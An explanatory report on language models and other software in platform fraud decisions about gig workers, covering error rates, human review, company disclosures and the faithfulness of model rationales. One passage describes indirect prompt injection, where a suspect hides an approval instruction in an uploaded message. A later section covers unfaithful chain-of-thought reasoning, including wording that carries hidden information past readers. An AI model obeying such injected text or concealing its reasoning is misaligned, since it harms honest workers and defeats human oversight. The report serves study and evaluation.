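# Language models in fraud decisions about platform workers: written reasons, error rates and human review

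## What happens when a platform suspects a worker of fraud?

Platform workers use an app or a website to find paid work, such as driving passengers, delivering meals, freelancing, labeling data or selling goods. When a platform company suspects a worker of fraud, it may *deactivate* the account, removing the worker's access temporarily or permanently. Some companies now use large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write prose) for parts of this work. However, most wrongful deactivations on public record resulted from older software, human error or a mixture of the two. In a recent case from Chicago, outsiders can't easily tell which was the cause.

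Early in 2026, Uber deactivated a Chicago-area driver's account for alleged fake documentation. The document was a genuine temporary driver's licence that she had downloaded from the Secretary of State's website. Knowles and Green (2026), reporters for the television station ABC7, write in *Uber deactivation blunder* that she submitted it twice, called Uber about eight times and appealed electronically, but Uber rejected the appeal. Her permanent licence did not help either. Days after the reporters asked Uber about the case, the company restored her account, apologised, and paid her an estimate of what she could have earned in the three months she had lost.

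The driver said that Uber's telephone representatives told her an AI system had flagged the licence. Uber said that a human, not AI, had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". Both accounts can be true, since a person can wrongly confirm a suspicion raised by a machine. Uber described roughly this two months later in ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026), which covers several more drivers whom Uber took back. The company said that "detection systems" may flag a driver first but that a human reviewer made the errors in these cases. Neither report mentions a language model.

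### From signal to appeal

A case starts with signals, the traces that an account leaves in the platform's records. DoorDash (2024) lists login anomalies, suspicious patterns of activity, and account details that are inconsistent or repeated. Software can act on these signals using rules or risk scores. A rule fires when a fixed condition is met, such as several devices being online at once under one account. Uber's *Driver Access to the Platform* (2023), a set of slides for Minnesota, gives this as a sign of fraud. A risk score is a number that a statistical model, trained on past cases, computes from many signals together. The platform picks a threshold and looks at the accounts that score above it. Both methods produce a *flag*, which marks an account as possibly fraudulent before any person or system has decided that it is.

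The next step depends on the company and what it suspects. DoorDash asks the courier for a new selfie before the next delivery, and a human agent reviews the case if the courier fails that check. A *verdict* is the outcome that a person or system gives a case. Here the possible verdicts are to approve the account, reject it, or *escalate* the case, which means passing it to a human reviewer without deciding it.

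It is hard to tell how much of this people do at Uber. According to the 2023 slides, the "vast majority" of decisions about access involved human review. In 2025 a spokeswoman said that some deactivations were still automated, depending on how straightforward the issue was, according to The Star's *They were deactivated from delivering. Their finances were devastated* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. By June 2026 Uber was telling ABC7 that it deactivates no driver without a human review. The practice may have changed along with the wording, but Uber gave no figures with any of these statements for how long reviewers spend on a case or how often they disagree with the flag.

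The platform then notifies the worker, who can appeal. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), the company gives written notice when it deactivates a driver. The driver has 30 days to appeal and can add written information, dashcam video or police reports. Uber answers within 14 days unless something outside its control prevents it. In practice, workers can get little explanation. Steve McDougall, a Massachusetts courier in the New York Times article, received an email in November 2023 that cited "fraudulent activity" without elaborating. He appealed at once but could say little except that he worked six days a week and had done nothing wrong. Three months later, Uber repeated the accusation.

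Uber's *Fraudulent Use Policy* allows the company to deactivate an account temporarily while it investigates suspected fraud. A flagged worker may therefore lose access long before any verdict, which is in effect a penalty.

### Fraud and its honest look-alikes

Platforms have good reason to look for fraud. Between November 2020 and February 2021, five people got DoorDash to pay for deliveries that never took place. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of Conspiracy To Steal More Than $2.5 Million From DoorDash Sentenced*, they created fake customers and fake drivers, used insider access to assign the fake customers' orders to the fake drivers, and then manipulated the system so that it paid for individual orders hundreds of times. All five pleaded guilty, and four received prison terms of 12 to 25 months.

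Collusion between customers and drivers might show up in trip records as the same people meeting repeatedly, but so might frequent orders from a regular customer. Uber had deactivated McDougall and another courier, a retired police officer, with identically worded emails. Both had often delivered to a woman who worked from home while caring for a foster child, ordered from Dunkin' several times a day and tipped well. The article raises the possibility that Uber's software flagged the three of them as colluding. Uber confirmed only "a pattern of unusual behavior", and it reinstated both men after another review.

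False locations are a second source of loss. Ride-hailing fares rise ("surge") where demand is high, so a driver who fakes a location can collect surge fares from somewhere else. In December 2024, prosecutors charged two men with selling hacked phones and location-faking apps to more than 800 drivers, who allegedly earned over $40 million with them (U.S. Department of Justice, *Two Individuals Charged in Multi-Million Dollar Scheme to Defraud Rideshare Customers*). No court had yet tested the allegations. Platforms also treat cruder tricks with time and distance as fraud. Uber has temporarily suspended European drivers because its systems flagged them as taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not mean to finish, as Reuters reported on Euronext. Uber's Colorado policy treats a late tap on "Delivered" as possible fraud when the reason is illegitimate, but a lost phone connection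 at the customer's door can cause the same delay.

Forged documents can put someone on the road who would have failed the checks, but ordinary discrepancies can look like forgery. One driver in ABC7's second report had a new licence without his middle initial, because his birth certificate doesn't have one. Another had changed her licence to her married name. Uber's own policy lists phone screenshots, photocopies and partly visible pages as "common missteps" under the heading of fraudulent documents, which suggests that a clumsy upload and a forgery can look alike.

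The remaining kinds of fraud concern who is behind an account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme* describes a scheme that used both shared and duplicate accounts. The man opened driver accounts with stolen identities, rented some of the accounts to people who could not pass a background check, and collected referral bonuses by having his fake drivers refer one another. He was sentenced to 70 months in prison. Prosecutors charged him and 17 other people in 2021. The department's *U.S. v. Wemerson Dutra Aguiar and U.S. v. Priscila Barbosa, et al* gives the government's estimate that the whole scheme used the stolen identities of more than 2,000 people.

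*Algorithms of Suspicion* (Irani, 2026) gives the fullest account of innocent workers who appear to be one person using two accounts. It studies Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small data tasks, such as labelling images or answering academic surveys, for a few cents or dollars each. Everything Amazon knows about a worker depends on the assumption that each login belongs to one person. Amazon suspended a mother and her son who both worked from her house, and so shared a wifi router and an internet address, because it took the second login for one person trying to get paid twice for the same survey. The company reversed the decision only after organisers from Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, brought the case to an Amazon manager.

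Irani gives further examples from Amazon Fraud Detector, which sells Amazon's fraud-scoring methods to other companies. The software might rate someone as higher risk for sleeping on friends' couches away from a registered address, or for moving back and forth between San Diego and Tijuana. It also flags behaviour simply because it is unlike any previous behaviour by legitimate customers. The evidence is limited because Amazon does not disclose its methods, so Irani reconstructs them from patents, sales presentations and workers' experience. Irani also works with Turkopticon and writes openly on the workers' side. The story of the mother and son dates from 2020 or earlier, and the software in the study is conventional machine learning, not a language model.

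Some workers who resemble fraudsters have in fact broken a platform's rules. Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 platform workers in Bangladesh for *Ghostcrafting AI*. One had moved to Japan to study, found that his old freelancing account no longer worked, and opened a new one. The platform suspended both, he thinks because its algorithm flagged him as one person running several identities. He did have two accounts, and Uber, for instance, tells drivers in that situation to contact support instead of opening another. Others had plainly broken the rules. One worked under his elder brother's identity card because he was under 18, and another used a friend's remote desktop and American bank details to pass as a US freelancer, for better pay. Irani found Indian workers sharing a login after Amazon had refused them accounts. All of these people did the work, so whether deactivating them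 is a mistake depends on whether the platform is looking for theft or for any breach of its terms. Someone has to settle that before counting errors.

### What a language model can do that a score cannot

A risk score is a single number, so an analyst has to work backwards through the model to find out where it came from. Language models set out their reasoning in ordinary language that an analyst can examine, which *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) calls a fundamental advantage. They also accept less structured evidence, such as the free text, scanned invoices, chat logs and images in the online sellers' appeals that Du, Li and Huang (2026) describe in *Reviewing the Reviewer*. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists uses for fraud teams in banks, such as building timelines, finding links between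 the parties and drafting the case narrative.

If an initial is missing from a driver's licence, a score can show that two name fields do not match. A language model could, in principle, read his old and new licences and his message about his birth certificate, then write that the initial is the only difference, that the driver has explained it, and that a copy of the certificate would settle the matter. Text written to justify a verdict is called a *rationale*.

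Reviewers and drivers can argue with a model's written reasons more easily than with a number, but fluent reasons are not evidence that the model is right. The same model could write an equally fluent paragraph on why the licence is a forgery. It also cannot determine whether the Secretary of State issued a licence unless someone gives it access to that office's records.

### Counting the mistakes

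A *false positive* is a legitimate account that the system treats as fraudulent. A *false negative* is a fraudulent account that it lets through. Suppose, hypothetically, that a platform examines 100 accounts, 10 of which are fraudulent.

| | Treated as fraudulent | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Honest accounts | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
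| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the share of all examined accounts that are fraudulent, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The *false positive rate* is the share of honest accounts that the system treats as fraudulent, here 9 of 90, also 10%. *Precision* is the share of accounts treated as fraudulent that are fraudulent, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. The system therefore leaves 90% of honest workers alone, but more than half of the workers it acts against are honest.

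Calculating how often platforms wrongly accuse workers of fraud requires knowing which accounts were honest, and public data rarely include that. Knowles and Green examined the deactivations that ride-hailing companies had registered with the city of Chicago and found that alleged fraudulent information or documents accounted for just under 20% of them in 2024, almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in the first months of 2026. The city's data do not separate valid deactivations from mistaken ones, so the rise could reflect more forgery, more false positives, or only fewer deactivations for other reasons.

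Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas. Forty had been deactivated at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had eventually cleared them. The sample is not representative, and the survey covers deactivations for any reason, not only suspected fraud. It also cannot identify honest workers who were never cleared.

### What removal costs

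Permanent removal is uncommon by Uber's count. The company told Khafagy (2025), in *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices*, that fewer than 2% of its New York City drivers experienced one in the first half of 2025, largely for fraud and safety incidents. For the people concerned, the loss is immediate. McDougall had earned about $900 a week from two delivery apps. With one of them gone he made $500 in a good week, and his daughter's mother agreed to pause his child support. A Louisiana courier failed DoorDash's face check, possibly because he had cut his hair and trimmed his beard, and saw his weekly earnings fall from about $350 to $225 before DoorDash reinstated him three months later. (DoorDash said that a human agent, not an algorithm, had made that decision too.)

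Many workers have little money to fall back on when they lose access to a platform. In the Texas survey, 44 of the 127 workers could not have covered a $400 emergency. In a survey of California drivers from the Asian Law Caucus, 18% had lost their car and 12% their home after a deactivation. These figures again include deactivations for every cause, not just suspected fraud. Even a worker who wins may wait a long time. University of Washington researchers found a median of 11 weeks before reactivation among Seattle drivers who sought help.

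The platform's own loss from a false positive is harder to see, and Irani argues that it is small. Amazon loses a sale when it blocks an honest shopper, so it has to weigh preventing fraud against inconveniencing shoppers, but Mechanical Turk has more willing workers than it needs and can suspend them aggressively while losing little. Lyft, however, told Khafagy that unnecessary deactivations hurt its business. That is plausible where drivers are scarce, but less so where many applicants are waiting.

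Workers who lose their accounts can also lose money they have already earned. Uber's fraud policy lets the company hold or adjust earnings it links to suspected fraud, and a driver who also has a rider account may lose both accounts. On Mechanical Turk, suspended workers may be unable to reach wages in their Amazon account. Reinstatement usually doesn't make up for the lost weeks. Amazon gave the mother on Mechanical Turk a $10 gift card for two weeks without work. The Chicago driver did receive an estimate of her missing earnings, after a television station called.

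## Where do language models sit in these decisions, and what do they write?

A platform can have a language model do as little as summarise a case file or as much as decide an appeal. Between those extremes, the model can explain a risk score computed by other software, recommend a verdict to a reviewer, or decide some cases and leave the rest to people. The same model could do all of these jobs, but they differ in how many chances people have to catch its mistakes before a worker loses an account.

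*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) sorts the uses of large language models (LLMs) into seven roles. The roles describe the work a model does, but six of them can be roughly ranked by how much authority the model has.

| What the model does, from least to most authority | Gabani's roles | Who gives the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises a file or extracts facts from it | Retrieval interface, feature extractor | A person or another model |
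| Explains another model's score | Explanation generator | Usually a person |
| Recommends a verdict | Reviewer assistant | A person, who may disagree |
| Decides some cases | Classifier, escalation component | The model for some, people for the rest |
| Decides appeals | No separate role | The model |

The seventh role, the agent, could go on any line. An agent is a model that carries out several steps, such as querying databases, and can use the results to draft a summary or close an account. The escalation component has more power than its name suggests, because selecting the cases that go to a person also determines which workers' cases no person will see.

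### Summaries and extracted facts

Lyft uses Anthropic's model Claude to answer support requests from riders and drivers. The assistant passes complex disputes to human agents with a generated summary of the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Lyft reduces customer support time by 87% with Claude*. Lyft said in February 2025 that human agents would continue to handle deactivations and fraud (Sriram, 2025, *Ride-hailing platform Lyft ties up with Anthropic for AI-powered customer care*). Even without a verdict, a summary can influence an agent's decision. For example, if it leaves out a driver's offer to send a second document, the agent may never ask for that document.

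Monzo, a British bank, also gives its language model a narrow job, though one with more influence on the result. Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime* describes the process. Conventional models score every payment. If the risk is high, the bank interrupts the payment and asks the customer what it is for, and the customer can add an invoice, a chat screenshot or a voice note. A language model reads all this alongside what the bank knows about the payment. It then fills in set fields, such as how coherent the customer's account is, whether the evidence is relevant and what is missing. Another conventional model turns those fields into a probability of fraud, which the system combines with the original score. The payment then either goes ahead or is sent to a human investigator.

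Monzo does not ask the language model whether the payment is fraudulent, because it considers such models weak at *calibration*, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. In Monzo's experience, they can sort cases into low, medium and high risk but not much more finely. The bank reports that the system prevents over 20% more authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into making the payment. It also reports sending fewer legitimate payments to human reviewers, but gives no figure for this and doesn't describe the comparison behind the 20%.

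The customer telling the story at Monzo may well be the victim. A courier telling his story to a platform is in a worse position, because the platform suspects him of sharing an account. A low mark for coherence could mean that he is lying, or only that he wrote in a hurry in his second language.

### Explaining a score

Stripe handles payments for other platforms. Its software gives a risk score to each *connected account*, Stripe's term for a business that takes payments through a platform. A score of 90 or more means a probability above 90% that the account will cause losses, and a score of 50 to 89 means a probability in that range. Stripe adds "agentic" explanations for accounts in either band. One sample in Stripe's *Account fraud prevention* describes a business that charged a single card $1 or $2 at a time, retried within seconds after refusals and changed the billing address between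 attempts, as someone might when testing a stolen card.

The platform's own staff read the explanation, then dismiss the review or reject the account. Rejection disables the account permanently, and the platform has to contact Stripe to undo it. A platform can also write a rule that raises a review and pauses payouts at the same time, so a seller's payouts may stop before anyone reads the explanation.

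A reviewer could easily read too much into this text. The score covers losses from insolvency as well as fraud, so a struggling but honest business can score badly. Stripe's sample indicators, such as a login far from the business's location, are all grounds for suspicion, and none might lead a reviewer to doubt the score. An explanation can also be plausible without matching what produced the score.

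Uber's reviewers receive explanations too. Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the United States, gives the example of a driver whose GPS position jumps across the city. The system may flag this as a faked location, and the review team then gets "clear explanations of what triggered the flag". These could come from a language model or a fill-in-the-blank template, and Uber doesn't say which it uses. The report mentions generative AI for restaurant menus, but not in its passage on deactivation.

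Companies that check identities for other businesses sell similar tools. Biometric Update, a trade news site, describes two Socure tools, one that explains machine-learning decisions in plain language with one click and one that recommends outcomes for cases. Socure's *AI for identity, risk, compliance, age and workforce* lists "2 of 2" top gig platforms as Socure customers, but does not say whether they use these tools.

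### Recommending a verdict

Persona, another identity-check supplier, sells the product that comes closest to deciding worker fraud cases. Its agent reads identity documents, selfies, behavioural signals, earlier cases and information from the client's own systems. It recommends that the client approve, decline or escalate the case, and writes a structured summary of its reasons. By default a person makes the final decision, but according to Persona's *Introduction to Case Review Agents*, clients can choose types of case in which the agent's recommendation takes effect automatically. Human review can therefore vary between companies, and a worker may not be able to tell whether a person made the decision.

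Persona opened the agent to early customers in May 2026. Breitbach (2026), writing for the company in *Introducing early access for Case Review Agents*, says the agent matches reviewers' past decisions to approve or decline at least 90% of the time. This figure measures agreement with reviewers rather than correctness, so if a client's reviewers have been rejecting genuine licences, an agent that also rejects them will score well. Biometric Update reports that Persona has worked with the gig platform TaskRabbit, but there is no public evidence that TaskRabbit uses the agent.

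Researchers at Nanjing University and the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi built a model that writes something more like a court judgment. *A Progressive Visual-Logic-Aligned Framework for Ride-Hailing Adjudication* (Wu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to trips that a driver or passenger cancelled abnormally. The model reads the trip record and a map of the planned and actual routes. It reasons in a fixed order: the facts of the trip, what the map shows, which platform rules apply, and who is liable and how seriously.

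To create training examples, the researchers had language models write out such reasoning for past cases. They discarded examples whose verdict differed from the human one, as well as cases marked as ambiguous. The model was therefore trained on cases with clear answers, which may not prepare it well for unclear ones. It assigns blame for single trips and does not decide whether a driver keeps an account.

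### Deciding the case

Grab, which runs an app for rides, deliveries and payments in Southeast Asia, has automated most of its investigations into account takeovers, in which someone gains control of another person's account. Staff write the procedure in plain language as a tree of steps, each listing the data to fetch and the criteria for choosing the next step. One part of the system chooses the next step, and another runs the database queries and stores the results. The system then writes a report with a summary and a final decision.

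Grab reports that the agent has automated 87% of these cases since launch, cut the handling time from 22 minutes to 3, and achieved a "zero-error rate". It does not say how many cases there were or how it looked for errors. If the agent locked out a rightful owner who then gave up, the mistake might never have been counted. Grab also does not say whether the accounts belong to passengers, drivers or merchants, or whether a person can overrule the decision. The method would transfer easily to account sharing, since both kinds of investigation depend on whether the person using an account is its owner.

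Jagetia and Newton (2026), in *AI Agents in Action*, describe a similar system at Super.com, a consumer platform where risk scores had sometimes delayed credit for honest users. An agent from the supplier Socratix can review up to 950 accounts in under 45 minutes, and it removes routine cases from the human queue. The summary of their conference talk mentions a significant fall in false positives but gives no number.

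DoorDash has advertised for an *Engineering Manager, Consumer Fraud* to lead a team working on "LLM-powered decisioning" and automated enforcement against abuse of refunds, promotions, free trials and referrals. These systems assess customers, not couriers. The advert also mentions AI-assisted review, but not which decisions a person would make, and it doesn't distinguish existing systems from planned ones. DoorDash's 2024 description of its checks on couriers mentions a machine-learning model but not a language model.

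The fullest disclosure about people who sell their labour is a transparency report by the freelancing marketplace Upwork (2026). Upwork writes its guidance on investigating violations for both human reviewers and large language models. Language models evaluate all new job posts, all negative freelancer feedback and every listing in the Project Catalog, where freelancers sell set pieces of work. Automated systems accept or reject these listings with no human review, so language models seem to decide whether a freelancer may advertise a service. That decision affects the freelancer's income even though the account stays open.

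Job posts, which come from clients, get more human attention. In 2025 Upwork's automated models carried out about 37% of the takedowns they had flagged, and people reviewed the rest. Upwork requires the models that judge job posts to maintain at least 90% accuracy for mild penalties and 95% for permanent account blocks. A language model may therefore already help close some clients' accounts. For accounts in general, Upwork says it uses rules and machine-learning models, with identity checks and human review to confirm suspicions before a permanent block.

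Upwork and Uber both say that people review every appeal. At Amazon, a language model has produced verdicts on online sellers' appeals in the live workflow since January 2026. Du and colleagues compare these verdicts with the decisions of human checkers.

### What remains unpublished

Very little is public about whether language models decide if gig workers keep their accounts. None of the documents from Uber, Lyft, DoorDash or Upwork describes a language model making that decision. Instacart, which pays shoppers to collect and deliver groceries, has disclosed even less. Its *Keeping Our Platform Secure* describes identity checks and automatic logouts after suspicious activity. Its advert for a fraud-team job, *Senior Machine Learning Engineer*, lists experience with language models as "strongly" preferred, but that doesn't show what the company uses.

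Platforms may be using language models without saying so. Monzo withholds details that fraudsters could exploit, and Gabani suspects that other companies stay quiet for the same reason. A courier who receives a rejection cannot reliably tell from public documents whether a language model read the file.

Published research also leaves out much that a platform should know before relying on such a model. Gabani examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None reports calibration, a clear figure for the time a single decision takes, or the cost of a decision in dollars. One gives the running time for a batch of cases, and another counts the tokens (fragments of text) the model processed. Gabani found slightly more in content moderation, where 4 of 14 sources had some evidence on efficiency or cost.

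Missing figures on calibration, speed and cost matter to workers as well as engineers. Without calibration, a platform that rejects every account the model rates at least 90% likely to be fraudulent doesn't know how many honest people it will reject. If the model is slow, a suspended courier waits longer. The cost per case helps determine whether a platform can afford a careful second reading. Company posts report that Monzo's process takes under 10 seconds and Grab's about 3 minutes per case, but neither company gives a cost.

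Gabani is the survey's only author, so nobody else checked how the sources were classified. The survey covers only public literature, in which banks' own fraud systems barely appear. Gabani ran a targeted search for fairness audits and live systems in moderation, but no equally targeted search for latency and cost in fraud. This imbalance may exaggerate the difference between the fields. The count stops at May 2026, and a spot check in July found newer work on calibration and time limits, including a system that drafts documents for payment disputes.

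### An invented case: the courier with a new phone

Everything in this example is invented, including the platform's policy and the model's output. Marek has delivered meals in Cleveland for two years. His phone breaks, he buys another, and he moves in with his sister in Columbus, about 140 miles away. A risk model flags him for account sharing, which means letting someone else work under his name. The platform suspends his account and gives a language model this file:

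| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| E1 | Risk score of 87 out of 100, triggered by a new phone and a new city within three days |
| E2 | Old phone last used in Cleveland on 1 March at 9.40 pm; new phone first used in Columbus on 3 March at 11.15 am; old phone not used since |
| E3 | Selfie taken on 3 March, too dark for the face-matching software to give a result |
| E4 | Same bank account for payouts for two years |
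| E5 | Message from Marek: "My phone broke so I got a new one. I live with my sister in Columbus now." |
| E6 | Receipt for a phone, dated 2 March, in Marek's name |

The model also receives the platform's written policy:

- **P1.** Only the account holder may deliver. Reject the account if there is evidence of sharing.
- **P2.** A new phone or a new city is not evidence of sharing. Evidence of sharing means a clear selfie of someone else, or use of the account in two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time.
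- **P3.** Approve the account if a clear selfie matches the account holder. If there is neither a match nor evidence of sharing, escalate the case and state what is missing.

The platform asks for the answer in fixed fields, so that its software can act on the verdict while a reviewer reads the rest:

| Field | Model's output |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Escalate |
| Stated confidence | 80% |
| Rules applied | P2, P3 |
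| Evidence of sharing | None that meets P2 |
| Evidence against sharing | E2, E4, E6 |
| Missing | A clear selfie |
| Rationale | The account moved to a new phone and a new city within three days (E1). The courier had time to travel between the two places, and nobody has used the old phone since (E2). The bank account is unchanged (E4), and a receipt supports his explanation (E5, E6). The selfie is too dark to show who took it (E3). A reviewer should ask for another in better light. |

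This rationale is *grounded*, meaning a reader can trace each of its factual claims to evidence in the file. The stated confidence of 80% is harder to check, because the platform first has to compare many such figures with how the cases turned out.

Grounded claims can also support the wrong verdict. Suppose the model had written "Reject", with this rationale: "The account appeared on a new phone in a new city within three days. The selfie check did not confirm the courier's identity, and he has provided no proof of his new address." Every statement is true, but the rationale omits the unchanged bank account and the receipt, counts a dark photograph against the courier, and takes no account of P2. A reviewer who read only the rationale would have little reason to object.

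The wording of the policy matters as much as the evidence. *KDASO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), another study from DiDi and Nanjing University, examines how language models follow written instructions when they judge disputes. It criticises an instruction to check whether a driver made too many detours for not specifying what evidence to look at. An experienced human adjudicator would also consider traffic and the position of the pickup point. If P2 said only "check for suspicious changes of device or location", the model could reasonably count Marek's move against him.

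When Cheng and colleagues gave a model more instructions, it left a larger share of them out of its reasoning and performed worse, so a longer policy isn't necessarily safer. Marek's platform has three rules, but a real platform may have hundreds of pages of them. Written rules also go out of date. The same study describes drivers who use a device to fake their arrival at a pickup point, then blame the passenger for not turning up and collect compensation. The existing instructions didn't cover this trick, so a model that followed them would clear the driver.

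Marek's message is also a problem because the suspect wrote it. A fraudster could hide an instruction to approve the account in a message or an uploaded document, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Gabani cites a public competition in which all 13 leading models were vulnerable and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded. A platform must therefore ensure that its model treats Marek's words as evidence and never as instructions.

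What happens to Marek also depends on the model's role. If the model only explained the risk score, its explanation might include the new phone and the new city but leave out the receipt, which didn't affect the score. If it recommended a verdict, a reviewer could ask for the second selfie, though Marek would earn nothing from the platform while he waited. If the platform let the model decide cases alone, "Reject" in the first field would close his account, even if nobody read the rationale.

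## Does the written reasoning show why the model decided?

The model in Marek's case filled in its verdict first and its rationale last. Language models write in order, and each word depends on the words before it, so this rationale can't have helped produce the verdict. Unless the model had worked through the file in some earlier text, it wrote "Escalate" and then wrote reasons for escalating. They may still be the right reasons, but nobody can tell that by reading them.

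### Reasoning, justification and translation

Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*. Many recent models write thousands of tokens of this text, then a much shorter answer for the user. At best, a chain of thought can show the steps that led to the verdict, because the answer comes after it and can depend on it. For example, Marek's model might compare when the two phones were in use, work out that he could have made the journey, and conclude that there was no evidence of sharing.

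A justification written after the verdict can at best accurately describe the steps that led to it. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that models can do this reliably. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no separate record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so a platform that measures a model's accuracy without explanations and turns them on later is running a slightly different system from the one it tested.

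Sometimes a language model explains a score that other software computed, such as Marek's 87. At best, it can translate a list of factors and their weights into plain words. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which such translations over-interpreted the factors, left some out or invented causes. They recommend fixed output fields and a verification step. Of the three kinds of text, a translation should be the easiest to check, because a program can compare it with the original list.

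Marek's platform could have the model write its reasons before its verdict. This would be an easy change, but the verdict may still not depend on the reasons. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work in which models settled on their answers before they generated any reasoning. It also cites a finding that training models only on whether their answers were correct made their reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful, with no loss of accuracy. Training a model to match past verdicts could have the same effect.

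### Grounded, plausible and faithful

Besides being grounded in the case file, a rationale can be *plausible*, meaning that it convinces its readers or resembles the way a person would reason. It can also be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the verdict. A rationale can have any one of these qualities without the other two, as these invented reasons for rejecting Marek show:

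| Rationale | What produced the verdict | Its only good quality |
|---|---|---|
| "Payouts have gone to the same bank account for two years." | The dark selfie | Grounded: E4 confirms it, but it counts in Marek's favour |
| "The selfie shows another man, and someone is still using the old phone in Cleveland." | The risk score | Plausible: it would justify rejection if it were true |
| "Couriers who stay for two years usually sell their accounts." | That same belief | Faithful: nothing in the file supports it, and few reviewers would accept it |

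With a real model, nobody can simply look up the middle column.

The most awkward rationales are grounded and plausible but unfaithful. Suppose Marek's model escalates every account with a risk score above 80, whatever else is in the file. Its rationale about the dark selfie would still be true and sensible, and "Escalate" would still be the correct verdict. But the model would also escalate the account of a courier with a score of 87 and a clear, matching selfie, which the policy says to approve.

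Language models easily produce plausible reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute this partly to training that favours coherent, helpful answers and partly to the models' tendency to agree with people. How plausible a reason seems also depends on the reader. "The selfie check did not confirm the courier's identity" may convince someone new to the job, while a reviewer who knows face-matching software would ask whether the photograph was too dark.

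### Changing the file and asking again

The simplest test of faithfulness is to change one fact and see what happens to both the verdict and the rationale. Marek's platform could run it like this:

1. Give the model the original file 20 times and record every verdict and rationale.
2. Lower the risk score from 87 to 40 and leave everything else alone.
3. Give the model the changed file 20 times.
4. Compare the two sets.

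The policy doesn't mention the risk score, so the model should still escalate when the score changes. If most verdicts switch to "Approve", the score influenced the model, and rationales that never mention it are incomplete. The platform should also change a fact that the rationale treats as decisive. For example, adding a clear, matching selfie should turn "Escalate" into "Approve", and the new rationale should cite the match. If the model still escalates, the missing selfie was not its only reason and may not have been a reason at all.

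Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can change its answer. The platform therefore needs to run each file more than once and compare the effect of lowering the risk score with the effect of a harmless edit, such as an extra space. If the extra space changes three verdicts out of 20 and the lower risk score changes four, the test gives very little evidence that the score affects the verdicts.

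A related test removes the evidence that the rationale cites. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used this method alongside others and found that the results depended heavily on the model and the dataset. A model that passes the test in cases of account sharing could therefore fail it in cases of forged documents.

The results of removal are also harder to interpret. Suppose the model's written reason for rejecting Marek is the dark selfie, the platform deletes the selfie, and the model rejects him again. The selfie may have been irrelevant, the model may have had a second reason that was enough by itself, or it may treat a missing selfie as worse than a dark one. Models also fill gaps from general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite cases in which a model continued to label texts as positive or negative after researchers had removed every word that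 expressed a feeling.

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that tests of this kind are unsuitable for language models. That conclusion seems too strong for fraud cases, at least when the test changes a fact in the file. Mutilating a sentence makes the file unnatural, but a file with a lower risk score or a better photograph still looks like any other courier's.

If the model reasons before its verdict, testers can edit the reasoning too. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match such tests to the ways in which a chain of thought can mislead:

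- The model may have settled on its answer already and constructed the reasoning to fit. Testers plant something in the question that sways the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write at length in order to compute the answer, although the words do not describe the computation. Testers delete or corrupt steps and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
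- The wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. Testers rephrase the reasoning without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact words were doing hidden work.

No single test catches all three. Gabani cites an experiment in which researchers edited the intermediate steps and the model's predictions failed to follow.

### Comparing stated reasons with SHAP values

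Researchers can also check a model's stated reasons by measuring how much each piece of information affects its output. A common measure is the SHAP value (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the model's score among the facts that went into it.

Suppose the fraud model gives a typical account a score of 7. A new phone alone raises it to 17, a new city alone to 27, and both together to Marek's 87. The phone therefore adds 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after the city. Its SHAP value is the average, 35. The city adds 20 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes after the phone, so its value is 45. The two values add up to the 80 points between 7 and 87. With 20 facts there are too many orders to try, so the software samples a few. A SHAP value describes the model's behaviour, and a large value for the new city doesn't make moving house better evidence of fraud.

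In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small language models with freely available weights. The models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt, that a borrower would repay a loan, and that a finance worker's licence would expire. For 250 cases in each task, the researchers used SHAP values to calculate how much each numerical feature had moved the estimate. They then sorted the features by whether higher values raised the estimate, lowered it or did neither. In separate prompts, they asked each model to predict which of these three effects a feature would have.

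Averaged over the tasks, the models' answers agreed with the SHAP values for 25% to 50% of features, depending on the model. Guessing would be right for about 33%. When the prompt also asked for a short explanation, agreement rose to between 29% and 57%, but Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 33% with or without one. Some disagreements were about the features that mattered most. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models relied on the features' names, since words such as "cash" and "profit" sound positive, and they suggest replacing the names with neutral codes.

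These figures are weak evidence of how a current model would explain its verdict on Marek. The models tested were small, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and did poorly on the tasks themselves. More importantly, the researchers asked them about each feature in general, without showing them a case or their own decision. The results show that these models' stated expectations didn't match their behaviour. A platform could run a closer test by comparing the SHAP values for one courier's file with the model's rationale for that file.

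### Hints that models follow without mentioning

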